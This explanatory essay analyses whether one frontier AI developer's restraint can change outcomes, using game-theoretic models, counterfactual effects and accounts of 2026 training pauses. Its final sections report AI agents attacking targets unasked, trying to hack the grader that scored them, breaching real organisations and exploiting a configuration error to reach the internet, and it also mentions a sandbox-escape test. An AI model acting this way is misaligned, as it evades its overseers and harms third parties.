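# Can one AI developer's restraint change the outcome, or only restraint by several together?

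## What is restraint by an AI developer, and what could it change?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Such a company shows restraint when it chooses to do less than it could to advance or release AI, for example by halting a training run or withholding a finished model. Leading developers warn that the technology they sell could cause grave harm, yet they keep building it, and one reason their executives give is that stopping alone would be futile. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

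That reasoning has already changed Anthropic's rules. The company had pledged to stop training once its models reached a set threshold of capability, unless it could be certain that the result would be safe. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the main justification as a collective action problem: the level of catastrophic risk depends on what every frontier developer does, so a company that slowed down for safety while others did not would fall behind, and less responsible ones could take the lead. The analysis also records a second motive that has little to do with rivals. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very burdensome measures, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it.

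### The companies and why they compete

Three American companies make the most capable AI models at the end of 2026: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). All three released new flagship models within ten days in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The gaps between them are small. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Google was close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). On 11 November, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Two weeks later, a commentator's newsletter, *AI*, put OpenAI at 174 as well (Parekh, 2026).

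Meta, SpaceX and Chinese firms such as Alibaba and Moonshot follow them. Some of these followers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months on average, according to an Epoch AI figure cited in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Mantell and Stewart put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A leader's lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. Chinese firms have much less hardware at home with which to catch up. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China.

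Money explains a good part of the competition. Anthropic filed a prospectus for its stock market listing in October 2026. According to TechCentral.ie's report on the filing, more than 80% of the company's revenue in the last quarter came from models less than six months old, so skipping a generation would put most of its sales at risk. The company has also committed at least $417 billion to rent chips and servers, which is nearly 13 years of sales at the pace of early 2026, and it owes that money however the business performs. It also tells investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with competitors that don't have them. A prospectus is meant to list everything that might hurt shareholders, so its warnings need some discounting, but the revenue figure is hard to dispute.

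AI developers may be competing for more than sales. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as the point at which AI can train a more powerful successor on its own. The first company to reach that point might widen its lead over all the others. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement.

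Part of the motive is safety itself. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the firm as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version of the rules it rewrote in February, warns that responsible developers who fell behind would lose their ability to do safety research. A company can hold this view sincerely and also profit from it, which makes the view hard for outsiders to assess.

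### Pausing, withholding and sharing safety work

Pausing means stopping or slowing the training of more capable models for a time. Under a pledge that Anthropic has since abandoned, the company would stop training at a threshold and resume once its safety case was good enough. A period with few new models doesn't necessarily mean that developers are showing restraint. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (August 2026) compared the frontier to a motor race under a yellow flag, when every driver must slow down behind the safety car, but he admitted that the comparison was imperfect because there was no formal agreement to slow down. New models can also stop appearing because a company has hit technical trouble, even though it is still doing all it can to build them.

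Withholding means training a model but not releasing it, or releasing it only to a few users. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.2 on general sale in November 2026. It kept Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, for organisations that pass its verification programmes and for some business customers, as TecAdmin reports. OpenAI likewise offers GPT-6 Cyber only to security customers it has approved. In tests, GPT-6 Cyber uncovered 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser that nobody had known about, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A developer that withholds a model can still use it in-house and start training the next one immediately.

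Safety sharing means giving rivals one's safety methods, test results or incident reports. *AI #196*, by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), describes an Anthropic test named Siren, which checks whether AI agents will try to escape from one of 26 sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) when tempted. Any developer that ran the test on its own agents would learn something it might otherwise have missed. Sharing belongs with the other two because the developer again gives up a possible advantage for the sake of safety, though it is not strictly restraint, since the company can still train and release at full speed.

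### Four outcomes that restraint might change

People who argue over whether restraint would "change the outcome" often have different outcomes in mind.

- Whether anyone ever builds a dangerous system. Anthropic's prospectus describes the worry as AI that could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", in the words that Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes. To prevent such a system for good, everyone able to build it must refrain, or something must stop those who do not.
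- When it arrives.
- How risky it is on arrival. The same capability is less dangerous in a model whose makers have tested it thoroughly and can keep control of it.
- Who builds it first. This bears on the risk, since some developers take more care than others, and it also settles who holds the power that comes with the system.

A pause by one developer can change when a dangerous capability first arrives without changing whether anyone builds it. Suppose the leading developer would reach the capability in month 12 and its nearest rival in month 16, and the rival keeps to its schedule whatever the leader does. If the leader pauses for three months, it still arrives first, in month 15, and the pause has delayed the capability by three months. If the leader pauses for ten months, it arrives in month 22, but the rival gets there in month 16, so the delay is only four months and a different company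 builds the system. In general, when a developer with a lead of *g* months pauses for *p* months, the first arrival moves back by whichever is smaller, *p* or *g*.

One of Anthropic's remaining promises is similar. Anthropic says that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

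The value of a four-month delay depends on what else happens during it. Hashim and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that, by some estimates, recursive self-improvement could come as soon as the following summer. They also reported that California had just unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the laboratories. If such rules took effect during the delay, a pause that would otherwise only have postponed the system would also lower the risk, and might even prevent the system from being built. If nobody used the time, the same danger would arrive four months later, though the delay would still be worth something to the people alive during those months.

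### What it means to make a difference

The effect of a developer's restraint is the difference between what happens if it holds back and what happens if it does not, with everything up to the choice the same. Philosophers call this a counterfactual comparison because at most one of the two courses of events happens, and anyone judging the effect has to estimate the other.

To judge what a developer's restraint changed, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it, rather than compare before and after. Suppose a developer pauses in March and a rival releases a more dangerous model in June. The release does not show that the pause failed, since without the pause an equally dangerous model might have come out in April. If the rival had instead released nothing that spring, the reason might have been a shortage of chips rather than the pause.

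The comparison must also specify whether rivals can respond to the developer's choice. If their actions are held fixed, the comparison measures the direct effect of that choice. If they can respond, it measures the total effect, which can be very different. In the example above, the direct effect of the ten-month pause is a four-month delay. The total effect depends on the rival's response, which can't be predicted from the arithmetic. If the rival sees an opportunity, speeds up and arrives in month 13, the total effect is a one-month delay. If it instead takes the pause as permission to be careful and pauses for five months itself, it arrives in month 21, and the total effect is a nine-month delay.

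One developer's restraint can also make the outcome worse. Anthropic says in its policy that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, the result could be a world that is "less safe", because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. People often also claim that such a pause would change nothing. Both claims can be true only if they concern different outcomes. For example, a pause might not affect whether a system is built, but might lead to a less careful developer building it. The claim that a pause would change nothing also needs to be more specific, since it could mean that a developer can't change the outcome, can't change what its rivals do, or can't make a difference even as part of a group.

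### Two pictures of the choice

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of the developers' position, and one set of invented figures can illustrate both. Two developers, A and B, can each race or hold back. If only one races, it gets a prize worth 5 and the other gets nothing. If both race, they split the prize and get 2.5 each. If both hold back, each gets 3, because they share the market and avoid the extra costs of rushing. If either or both race, there is also a chance of a catastrophe that reduces everyone's payoff to zero.

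If that chance is 20%, a lone racer can expect 5 × 0.8 = 4, and two racers can expect 2.5 × 0.8 = 2 each. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A does better by racing (4 rather than 3). If B races, A still does better by racing (2 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices in which neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. Racing remains each side's best choice even when both understand that it leads to a worse result for both.

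Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development has this structure. He names five conditions for it: several independent actors, choices that harm others, a higher payoff from racing whatever the others do, a worse result when everyone races than when nobody does, and obstacles to enforcing an agreement. The third matters most, because without it the dilemma disappears. His preliminary working paper says voluntary pauses "fail to materialize", but he wrote that in December 2025, before the pauses of 2026. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about states. In its model, the United States and China race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off, because being second would be worse still. Voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to help in the model because they don't change the payoffs.

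If the chance of catastrophe rises to 60% and nothing else changes, the lone racer can expect 5 × 0.4 = 2, and two racers can expect 2.5 × 0.4 = 1 each.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if all of them stay at their posts, though any one of them can leave to chase a hare alone. A now does best to hold back if B holds back (3 against 2), but still does best to race if B races (1 against 0). There are therefore two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both race, and which one the developers reach depends on what they expect of each other. Let *t* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back brings A 3*t* on average, and racing brings 2*t* + (1 − *t*), or 1 + *t*, so holding back is better when *t* exceeds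 one half. In the first table, racing is better for A however likely B is to hold back.

A voluntary agreement doesn't help players in a prisoner's dilemma unless it comes with penalties or rewards that change their payoffs. In a stag hunt, it can work without them by giving each player good reason to expect the other to keep to it.

On these figures the switch comes at a 40% chance of catastrophe, where the lone racer's expected gain falls to 3. That percentage is specific to the example, but for real developers too, the outcome depends on whether a company would rather race ahead of restrained rivals or be restrained along with them. Companies are more likely to prefer racing, and so to face a prisoner's dilemma, if the prize goes mostly to whoever arrives first, as it might if recursive self-improvement let the leader pull away. The same is true if the danger is small, or if it falls mainly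 on the public and so hardly affects the company's own expected gain.

The stag hunt fits better if disaster would ruin the winner along with everyone else. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models both a commercial prize that depends on arrival dates and a catastrophe that can start at any one laboratory and wipes out the stakes of them all. Harm short of catastrophe could also be shared. Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident with any company's frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry. The stag hunt also fits better if the prize for coming first is small, and TechCentral.ie notes that none of the three leading companies' paid models has stayed on top for long. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) proposes in its subtitle that self-interest could drive countries towards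 a moratorium on superintelligence, which is the cooperative equilibrium of the stag hunt.

Developers act on their own estimates of the danger, and those estimates can differ. Suppose developer A puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% and developer B puts it at 20%. A would be willing to hold back alongside a developer it trusted to do the same. But B will race whatever A does, and once A knows this, its best response is to race too.

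## What would have to be true for one developer's restraint to change nothing?

If developer B will race whatever developer A does, A can't slow B down by holding back. A's restraint may still change the outcome, because A stops adding risk and gives up its head start. If we write the outcome as a function of what each developer does, we can check which claims of futility follow from which others.

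### The outcome as a function of everyone's choices

Let three developers, A, B and C, each choose to race or to hold back, and call their choices *a*, *b* and *c*. The outcome depends on all three:

outcome = *f*(*a*, *b*, *c*)

Here *f* is a rule that gives one outcome for each combination of choices. The outcome could be whether anyone builds a dangerous system (1 for yes, 0 for no), the month the first such system arrives, or the chance of a catastrophe. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, discusses a case with this structure, in which two snipers hit the same victim at the same moment. The victim dies if either sniper shoots, so neither could have prevented the death alone, but the two together could have.

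B and C may also respond to A. Let *b*₁ and *c*₁ be what they do if A races, and *b*₂ and *c*₂ what they do if A holds back. The direct and total effects of A's restraint are then:

direct effect = *f*(hold, *b*₁, *c*₁) − *f*(race, *b*₁, *c*₁)

total effect = *f*(hold, *b*₂, *c*₂) − *f*(race, *b*₁, *c*₁)

What the rivals' response adds is:

response effect = *f*(hold, *b*₂, *c*₂) − *f*(hold, *b*₁, *c*₁)

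The direct effect and the response effect sum to the total effect because the term *f*(hold, *b*₁, *c*₁) cancels. Statisticians split effects in the same way when treating one person also affects others. *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (2015) describes the total effect in such cases as the sum of a direct effect and an indirect effect.

### Three kinds of independence

A's choice has act-outcome independence if, with the other developers' choices fixed, the outcome is the same whether A holds or races. In symbols, *f*(hold, *b*, *c*) = *f*(race, *b*, *c*). The condition can be true for some choices by B and C and false for others. When A says that stopping alone would be futile, the relevant choices are *b*₁ and *c*₁, the ones B and C would make if A raced. For those choices, the condition means that A's direct effect is zero.

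Act-act independence means that the other developers act the same whichever act A chooses, so that *b*₂ = *b*₁ and *c*₂ = *c*₁. This can be true however much A's own work matters. Governments' choices are often not independent in this way. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett notes that the United States' refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases affected its allies. Australia also stayed out, and Canada ratified only after some hesitation.

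Collective independence holds for a group of developers, such as A and B, if the outcome is the same whatever they jointly do, even if one holds back while the other races. This takes into account how outsiders (here C) would respond. A claim that "we" cannot change the outcome is incomplete unless the group is specified, since the answer for A and B may differ from the answer for all three. For a group of one, collective independence means that the developer's total effect is zero.

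### One example with three different outcomes

Suppose developers A, B and C would reach a dangerous capability in months 12, 15 and 21, respectively. Each developer that races adds an independent 20% chance of catastrophe. A developer that holds back stays out for good, and for now we assume that no developer reacts to what the others do. If all three race, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%.

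| Who holds back | Does anyone build the system? | First arrival | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Yes | Month 12 | 48.8% |
| A | Yes | Month 15 | 36% |
| B | Yes | Month 12 | 36% |
| A and B | Yes | Month 21 | 20% |
| A, B and C | No | Never | 0% |

If the question is whether anyone builds the system, restraint by A alone or by A and B together changes nothing. If all three hold back, nobody builds it.

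A's restraint alone delays the date by three months, and B's alone doesn't delay it at all. If both hold back, the delay is nine months, so B's restraint adds six months once A has stopped but nothing while A is racing. They don't have to stay out permanently to get the full delay, because a pause of nine months by A and six by B would bring both to month 21, level with C.

A developer with no lead is in B's position. Anthropic and OpenAI had equal scores on Epoch AI's index in November 2026. If equal scores meant that the two would reach the next dangerous capability on the same day, neither could delay the capability alone, but together they could delay it until the third company reached it.

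The chance of catastrophe falls by 12.8 percentage points when A drops out, another 16 when B follows, and the last 20 when C does. The reductions grow because the risks overlap. If B's system causes a catastrophe, it matters little whether A's would have caused one too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses cumulative hazard, a measure of danger that adds up across laboratories, and converts the total *H* into a probability with the formula 1 − *e*^(−*H*). A 20% chance is a hazard of about 0.22, and each of the three developers removes that amount by holding back.

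These figures depend on the risks being independent. Suppose instead that all three developers use the same training method, and there is a 20% chance that it has a fatal flaw. The chance of catastrophe is then 20% whether one developer races or three do, so A's restraint no longer lowers it. A developer therefore has more reason to say that it can't reduce the risk alone if it believes its rivals' systems would fail in the same way as its own.

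### Which claims follow from which

If a developer's restraint has both act-outcome and act-act independence, its total effect is zero. The proof takes three steps.

1. By act-act independence, B and C do the same thing whether A races or holds back, so *b*₂ = *b*₁ and *c*₂ = *c*₁.
2. Putting *b*₁ and *c*₁ in place of *b*₂ and *c*₂ turns the formula for the total effect into the formula for the direct effect.
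3. By act-outcome independence, the direct effect is zero.

Neither condition is enough alone. In the example, nobody responds to A, yet A's restraint delays the system's first arrival by three months. Suppose instead that B and C copy A. A's direct effect on whether anyone builds the system is still zero, because either rival would build it if both kept racing. But since both copy A, A's restraint prevents anyone from building it.

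A's restraint can change the outcome even when A's own contribution and the rivals' response each show zero effect when tested separately. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined a "natural indirect effect", described in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019), which measures what changes when the intermediate factors shift as if someone had acted, while the action itself stays the same. Here, B and C would hold back while A keeps racing, and A would then build the system itself. The natural indirect effect is therefore zero, like the direct effect, yet the total effect is the difference between a world with the system and a world without it. The response effect defined above therefore has to be measured with A already holding back.

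Restraint by all the developers together can change the outcome even when restraint by any one of them would not. Suppose all three are racing and none responds to what the others do. Each can truthfully say that its own restraint would not affect whether someone builds the system or what the others do, but the three can still prevent it from being built if they all hold back.

If A and B are collectively independent, that does imply that neither one's restraint has any total effect, however the other reacts. If A alone holds back, B may go on racing or do something else. Either way, the pair's actions are still one of the things they can do jointly, so the outcome is the same as before. The argument assumes that C responds to what A and B do, whether or not they agreed on it beforehand. It also leaves the direct effect open, since A's restraint might have helped if C had not undone it.

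If one company's restraint would change the outcome, then a group of developers that includes that company is not powerless. Anyone who claims that a group is powerless must therefore also hold that each of its members is.

A weaker claim, that the outcome is the same whether every developer races or all pause equally, would not show that one developer's restraint changes nothing. Suppose that without a pause, A, B and C would build the system in months 12, 15 and 21. If all three pause for six months, they arrive in months 18, 21 and 27, and A is still first. But if A pauses alone, it arrives in month 18, after B. The weaker claim covers only two of the group's possible joint acts, and A's solo pause is a third.

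### When rivals cancel the effect

A's restraint can also change nothing when neither individual independence holds, because the effect of A's dropping out and the effect of its rivals' reaction can cancel. With all three developers racing, each with a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe is 48.8%. If A drops out while B and C carry on as before, that chance falls to 36%. But suppose B and C cut back on testing to take advantage of A's absence, and each raises its own risk to about 28.4%. The chance that neither causes a catastrophe is then 0.716 × 0.716, or about 0.512, which puts the overall chance of catastrophe back at about 48.8%.

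Small changes in how B and C react would change the result. If each raised their risk to only 25%, the total would be 43.8%, and A's restraint would still have lowered it by five points. If each went to 35%, the total would be 57.8%, and A would have increased the overall risk by stopping. If A's example led each of them to lower their risk to 15%, the total would fall by 21 points to 27.8%, with only 12.8 points of that drop coming directly from A's restraint.

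B and C would stop at exactly 28.4% only by coincidence, unless something pulled them towards the old total. The economist Varian describes one such mechanism in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. Two people contribute effort to a shared computer system, and its reliability depends on the sum of their efforts. The second person sees what the first has done and tops it up to the total he wants. If he wants ten units, he adds six when the first person supplies four and ten when the first supplies none, so the first person's contribution changes only who does the work.

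The second person can't always offset what the first does. If the first supplied twelve units, the second could only cut his own contribution to zero, and the total would rise to twelve. In Varian's model, each unit of effort is also as hard to supply as the last. If further units became harder to supply, the second person would replace only part of what the first withdrew. A rival would therefore cancel the change exactly only if it had a fixed target and could easily reach it. A developer might have such a target for the safety of the industry as a whole, and do less testing when others do more. But it is harder to see why it would aim to keep the chance of catastrophe at 48.8%.

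Restraint can be partly offset even when there is no target. When some countries cut their pollution, their industries' costs rise and production moves to countries that have not cut theirs, where emissions go up. Barrett calls this trade leakage and observes that it in effect penalises the countries that act alone. The equivalent among AI developers would be customers leaving a company that has paused and paying its rivals, who then use the money to train faster.

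A rival's response can also cancel the effect of restraint on one outcome but not on another. If B responded to A's withdrawal by finishing three months early, the first system would still arrive in month 12, but B would control it. Only evidence can show which way rivals have actually moved when a developer held back.

### Weakest-link, best-shot and additive outcomes

How much one developer can do depends on how everyone's contributions combine. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good (something everyone can enjoy whether or not they paid for it) was the sum of what each person supplied. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two cases. Under the weakest-link rule the smallest contribution sets the amount for everyone, and under the best-shot rule the largest does. Varian illustrates the three rules with a city's defences. The strength of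 a single wall may depend on its builders' combined work or on the height of its lowest point, or the city may have several walls, of which only the highest counts.

Barrett counts disease eradication as a weakest-link good, because a disease survives if even one country fails to eliminate it. Knowing how to make a polio vaccine was a best-shot good, because researchers in the United States worked it out and the whole world uses the result. Cuts in greenhouse gases are additive, since it doesn't matter where they take place.

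Suppose that A, B and C take care to the levels 8, 5 and 2. An additive outcome is 15, a best-shot outcome 8 and a weakest-link outcome 2. One more unit of care from A raises the first two by one and leaves the weakest-link outcome where it was. C is the only developer that can raise that one. Many outcomes lie in between, and Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to his article, gives a formula for some of them. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight:

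*X* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

The outcome is additive if every weight is 1, and weakest-link if the smallest contribution has weight 1 and the rest have 0. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, an extra unit of care from C would add a full unit to the outcome, one from B would add half a unit, and one from A would add nothing.

When the outcome depends only on the least careful developer, a more careful one may be right that extra restraint on its part would change nothing, but it could still make the outcome worse by becoming reckless. If the least careful developer's level of care is 2, the outcome stays at 2 when A raises its care from 8 to 9, but drops to 1 if A lets its care fall to 1.

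Whether anyone builds a dangerous system is a best-shot outcome in terms of efforts to build it, because one success is enough. That makes it a weakest-link outcome in terms of restraint, since one developer that keeps going undoes the restraint of all the others. The date when the first such system arrives is also best-shot, because the fastest developer sets it. The chance of catastrophe is additive, at least on the hazard scale, if each laboratory is a separate source of danger. One developer's direct effect on an additive outcome can be small, but it is never zero. If 30 developers each added an independent 2% risk, the total risk would be about 45%, and one developer could lower it by about one percentage point.

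Varian shows that when a system's reliability depends on its weakest link, the person who makes the least effort, and people's costs of effort vary at random, the system becomes less reliable as more people join, because the person with the highest cost sets the level. A newcomer to frontier AI may likewise face a higher cost of taking care than any existing developer does, and this becomes more likely as more newcomers enter.

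Other developers' responses matter most in the weakest-link case. If all three developers take care at level 2 and A goes up to 5, the lowest level is still 2, so A has no direct effect. But *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) explains that the best reply in such games is to match the lowest contribution among the other players, so if A and B both moved up, C would gain by following. In Varian's two-person version, the second person sees the first person's choice before moving, and the first can bring both up to the highest level that the less keen of the two is willing to supply. The weakest-link game is a stag hunt with more than two levels of effort. Like the simpler stag hunt, it fits developers less well if the prize goes mainly to whoever comes first.

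### From "I cannot change it" to "we cannot change it"

A developer that says its restraint would be futile "because the others would carry on" is assuming that the others will keep racing. That may be true if it stops alone, but it can't be true if they all stop. Inferring "we cannot change it" from "I cannot change it" is a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of each member of a group must be true of the group.

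The inference would be valid if each developer's claim held no matter what the others did. The developers could then stop racing one at a time, and since no single stop would change the outcome, all of them together would not change it either. With A, B and C, however, the last one to stop does change the outcome. After A stops, someone still builds the system, and after B stops, C still builds it, but after C stops, nobody does. Before anyone had stopped, C could say as truthfully as A that its restraint would change nothing, but its claim was true only while A or B was racing.

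Sometimes a company that says restraint would "achieve nothing" means that restraint would not be worth what the company would give up. Barrett describes public goods that cost more than any single country would gain from them but less than all countries would gain together. A country may be able to supply such a good alone and still decline because it would lose more than it gained. Its refusal is no reason to think that its action would be ineffective.

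Countries acting together eradicated smallpox, which none could have done alone, but they could not eradicate yellow fever. Smallpox still killed between 1.5 and 2 million people in 1967. According to Barrett, the joint programme that then eradicated it cost roughly $100 million more than ordinary control and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. An attempt to eradicate yellow fever failed because monkeys in the border regions of Brazil carried the virus and could pass it on to people, so it would have survived even if every government had eliminated it among its own population. A claim that AI developers are collectively powerless needs similar evidence that a builder outside the group would produce the same outcome whatever the members did.

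## What have rivals done when one developer held back?

### How soon a rival would fill the gap

How much a rival can gain from another company's pause depends first on how far behind it is. The leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The gap can be even shorter at the top. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Fable 5.2 held the record alone for about two weeks in November before OpenAI matched it. Open-weight developers take about four months on average to catch up.

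An index built on benchmark results mostly covers models that outsiders can test, so it can miss a lead that a company keeps to itself. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. In October Amodei wrote on X that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. He had an incentive to overstate the loss, but a lead of a few months is plausible, and no public ranking would have shown it.

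Three of the 2026 pauses had a stated length, and all three were shorter than a three-month lead, counted here as 91 days.

| Pause | Length | Share of a three-month lead | Share of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | 14 days | 15% | 8% |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | 12% | 6% |
| Anthropic, November to January | at least 42 days | at least 46% | at least 23% |

A developer three months ahead could have taken any one of these pauses for its stated length and still arrived first. But Anthropic was level with OpenAI on the public benchmarks when it put off its next training run by six weeks. Unless Anthropic had a hidden lead, that delay could move the date only if OpenAI slowed down as well.

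The length of a pause is a rough measure of how much progress a developer loses. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its delay, and Amodei expects this to make up some of the lost time but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The net delay is therefore less than six weeks. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated from Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as WPXI reports. At that speed, six weeks of lost work equals about 12 weeks of work in late 2025.

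### How a pause could move rivals

A company that hurries because it fears being beaten has less reason to hurry once the company ahead of it stops. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If that is right, a leader that holds back should reduce some of the pressure on its rivals. In a stag hunt, a visible pause also gives the other developer a reason to expect restraint.

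A pause also gives rivals a chance to overtake. The temptation is strongest for a company close behind, since a six-week sprint can put it in the lead if it trails by two weeks but gains it little if it trails by a year. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former Trump official, and other technology commentators argued in September that slowing down merely lets adversaries catch up. Amodei partly agrees, writing that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China.

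Rivals might also copy the restraint. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and gives an example from recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He writes that after a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He doesn't name the companies or the practices, and he gives no figures. He adds that the method still works for a company that isn't in the lead, though less powerfully. A pause long enough for a developer to lose its lead would therefore also weaken its example.

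In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that a company setting an example from the front leads others to race for capability as well as safety. He also worries that job candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead rivals about how much recruits care about it. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

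Rivals can also learn from a pause. If a company stops because its new model turned out to be dangerous, its rivals learn that their own next models may be dangerous too, and that the dangerous capability is within reach.

Finally, a pause can draw in politicians. Berkowitz, writing 51 days before the midterm elections, suggested that publicly putting safety ahead of growth might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it didn't choose. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. A company that fears such a law has a reason to join the restraint, but it may also suspect that the company calling for rules hopes to profit from them. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made that charge against Amodei's proposals in November. Le Pogam argued that rules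 aimed at laboratories with large legal teams would let incumbents write the rules and shut others out.

### The accidents and pauses of the summer

The summer's pauses followed accidents with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes agents that attacked targets without being asked, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack into the "grader" that scored their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that Anthropic's models had also breached three real organisations, during misconfigured tests that dated back to April.

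Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations of its models and, for several weeks, stopped using some of its riskier environments for reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries things and is rewarded for success). It described both steps in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The steps covered only part of its work, the activities in which agents were most likely to escape.

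OpenAI announced its own slowdown on 18 August. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems, test their defences and monitor its models more closely. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

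OpenAI gave two reasons for the slowdown: the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety rules. Neither had to do with a rival's restraint. The slowdown didn't keep Astra off the market for long. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI had launched it by 11 September and that customers were using it so heavily that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

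That shortage of computing power lends some support to a less flattering explanation for the pause, that the companies had run out of computing capacity. In August, Siegler listed this among the explanations cynics might offer, along with wanting to shut out competitors and wanting to control spending before a stock market listing. A company short of chips gives up less when it pauses a training run, because it can use the chips to serve customers. But the shortage Siddiqui describes came after the August pause and resulted from Astra's popularity, so it can't explain the pause unless OpenAI was already short of capacity. The listing is a weaker explanation for OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

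Not all other companies slowed down in August. PYMNTS's headline, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, contrasted OpenAI's pause with Meta's acceleration. Siegler noted that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon had said they were comfortable with others leading at the frontier, which he attributed largely to complaints about cost. So some companies had reasons to ease off that were unrelated to safety or to anyone else's pause.

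OpenAI also announced the two-week pause only after it had ended. A developer's pause has its direct effect from the first day, but it can't influence rivals until they know about it. By the time of the announcement, only the hold on the large run was still in force, and it lasted another ten days.

### OpenAI's 11 days in September

In September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then suspended training of its most capable models. After 11 days, on 1 October, it resumed training them with reinforcement learning and using them internally, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Unlike the August pause, this one also covered the company's own use of its best models. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1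 Astra around the same time.

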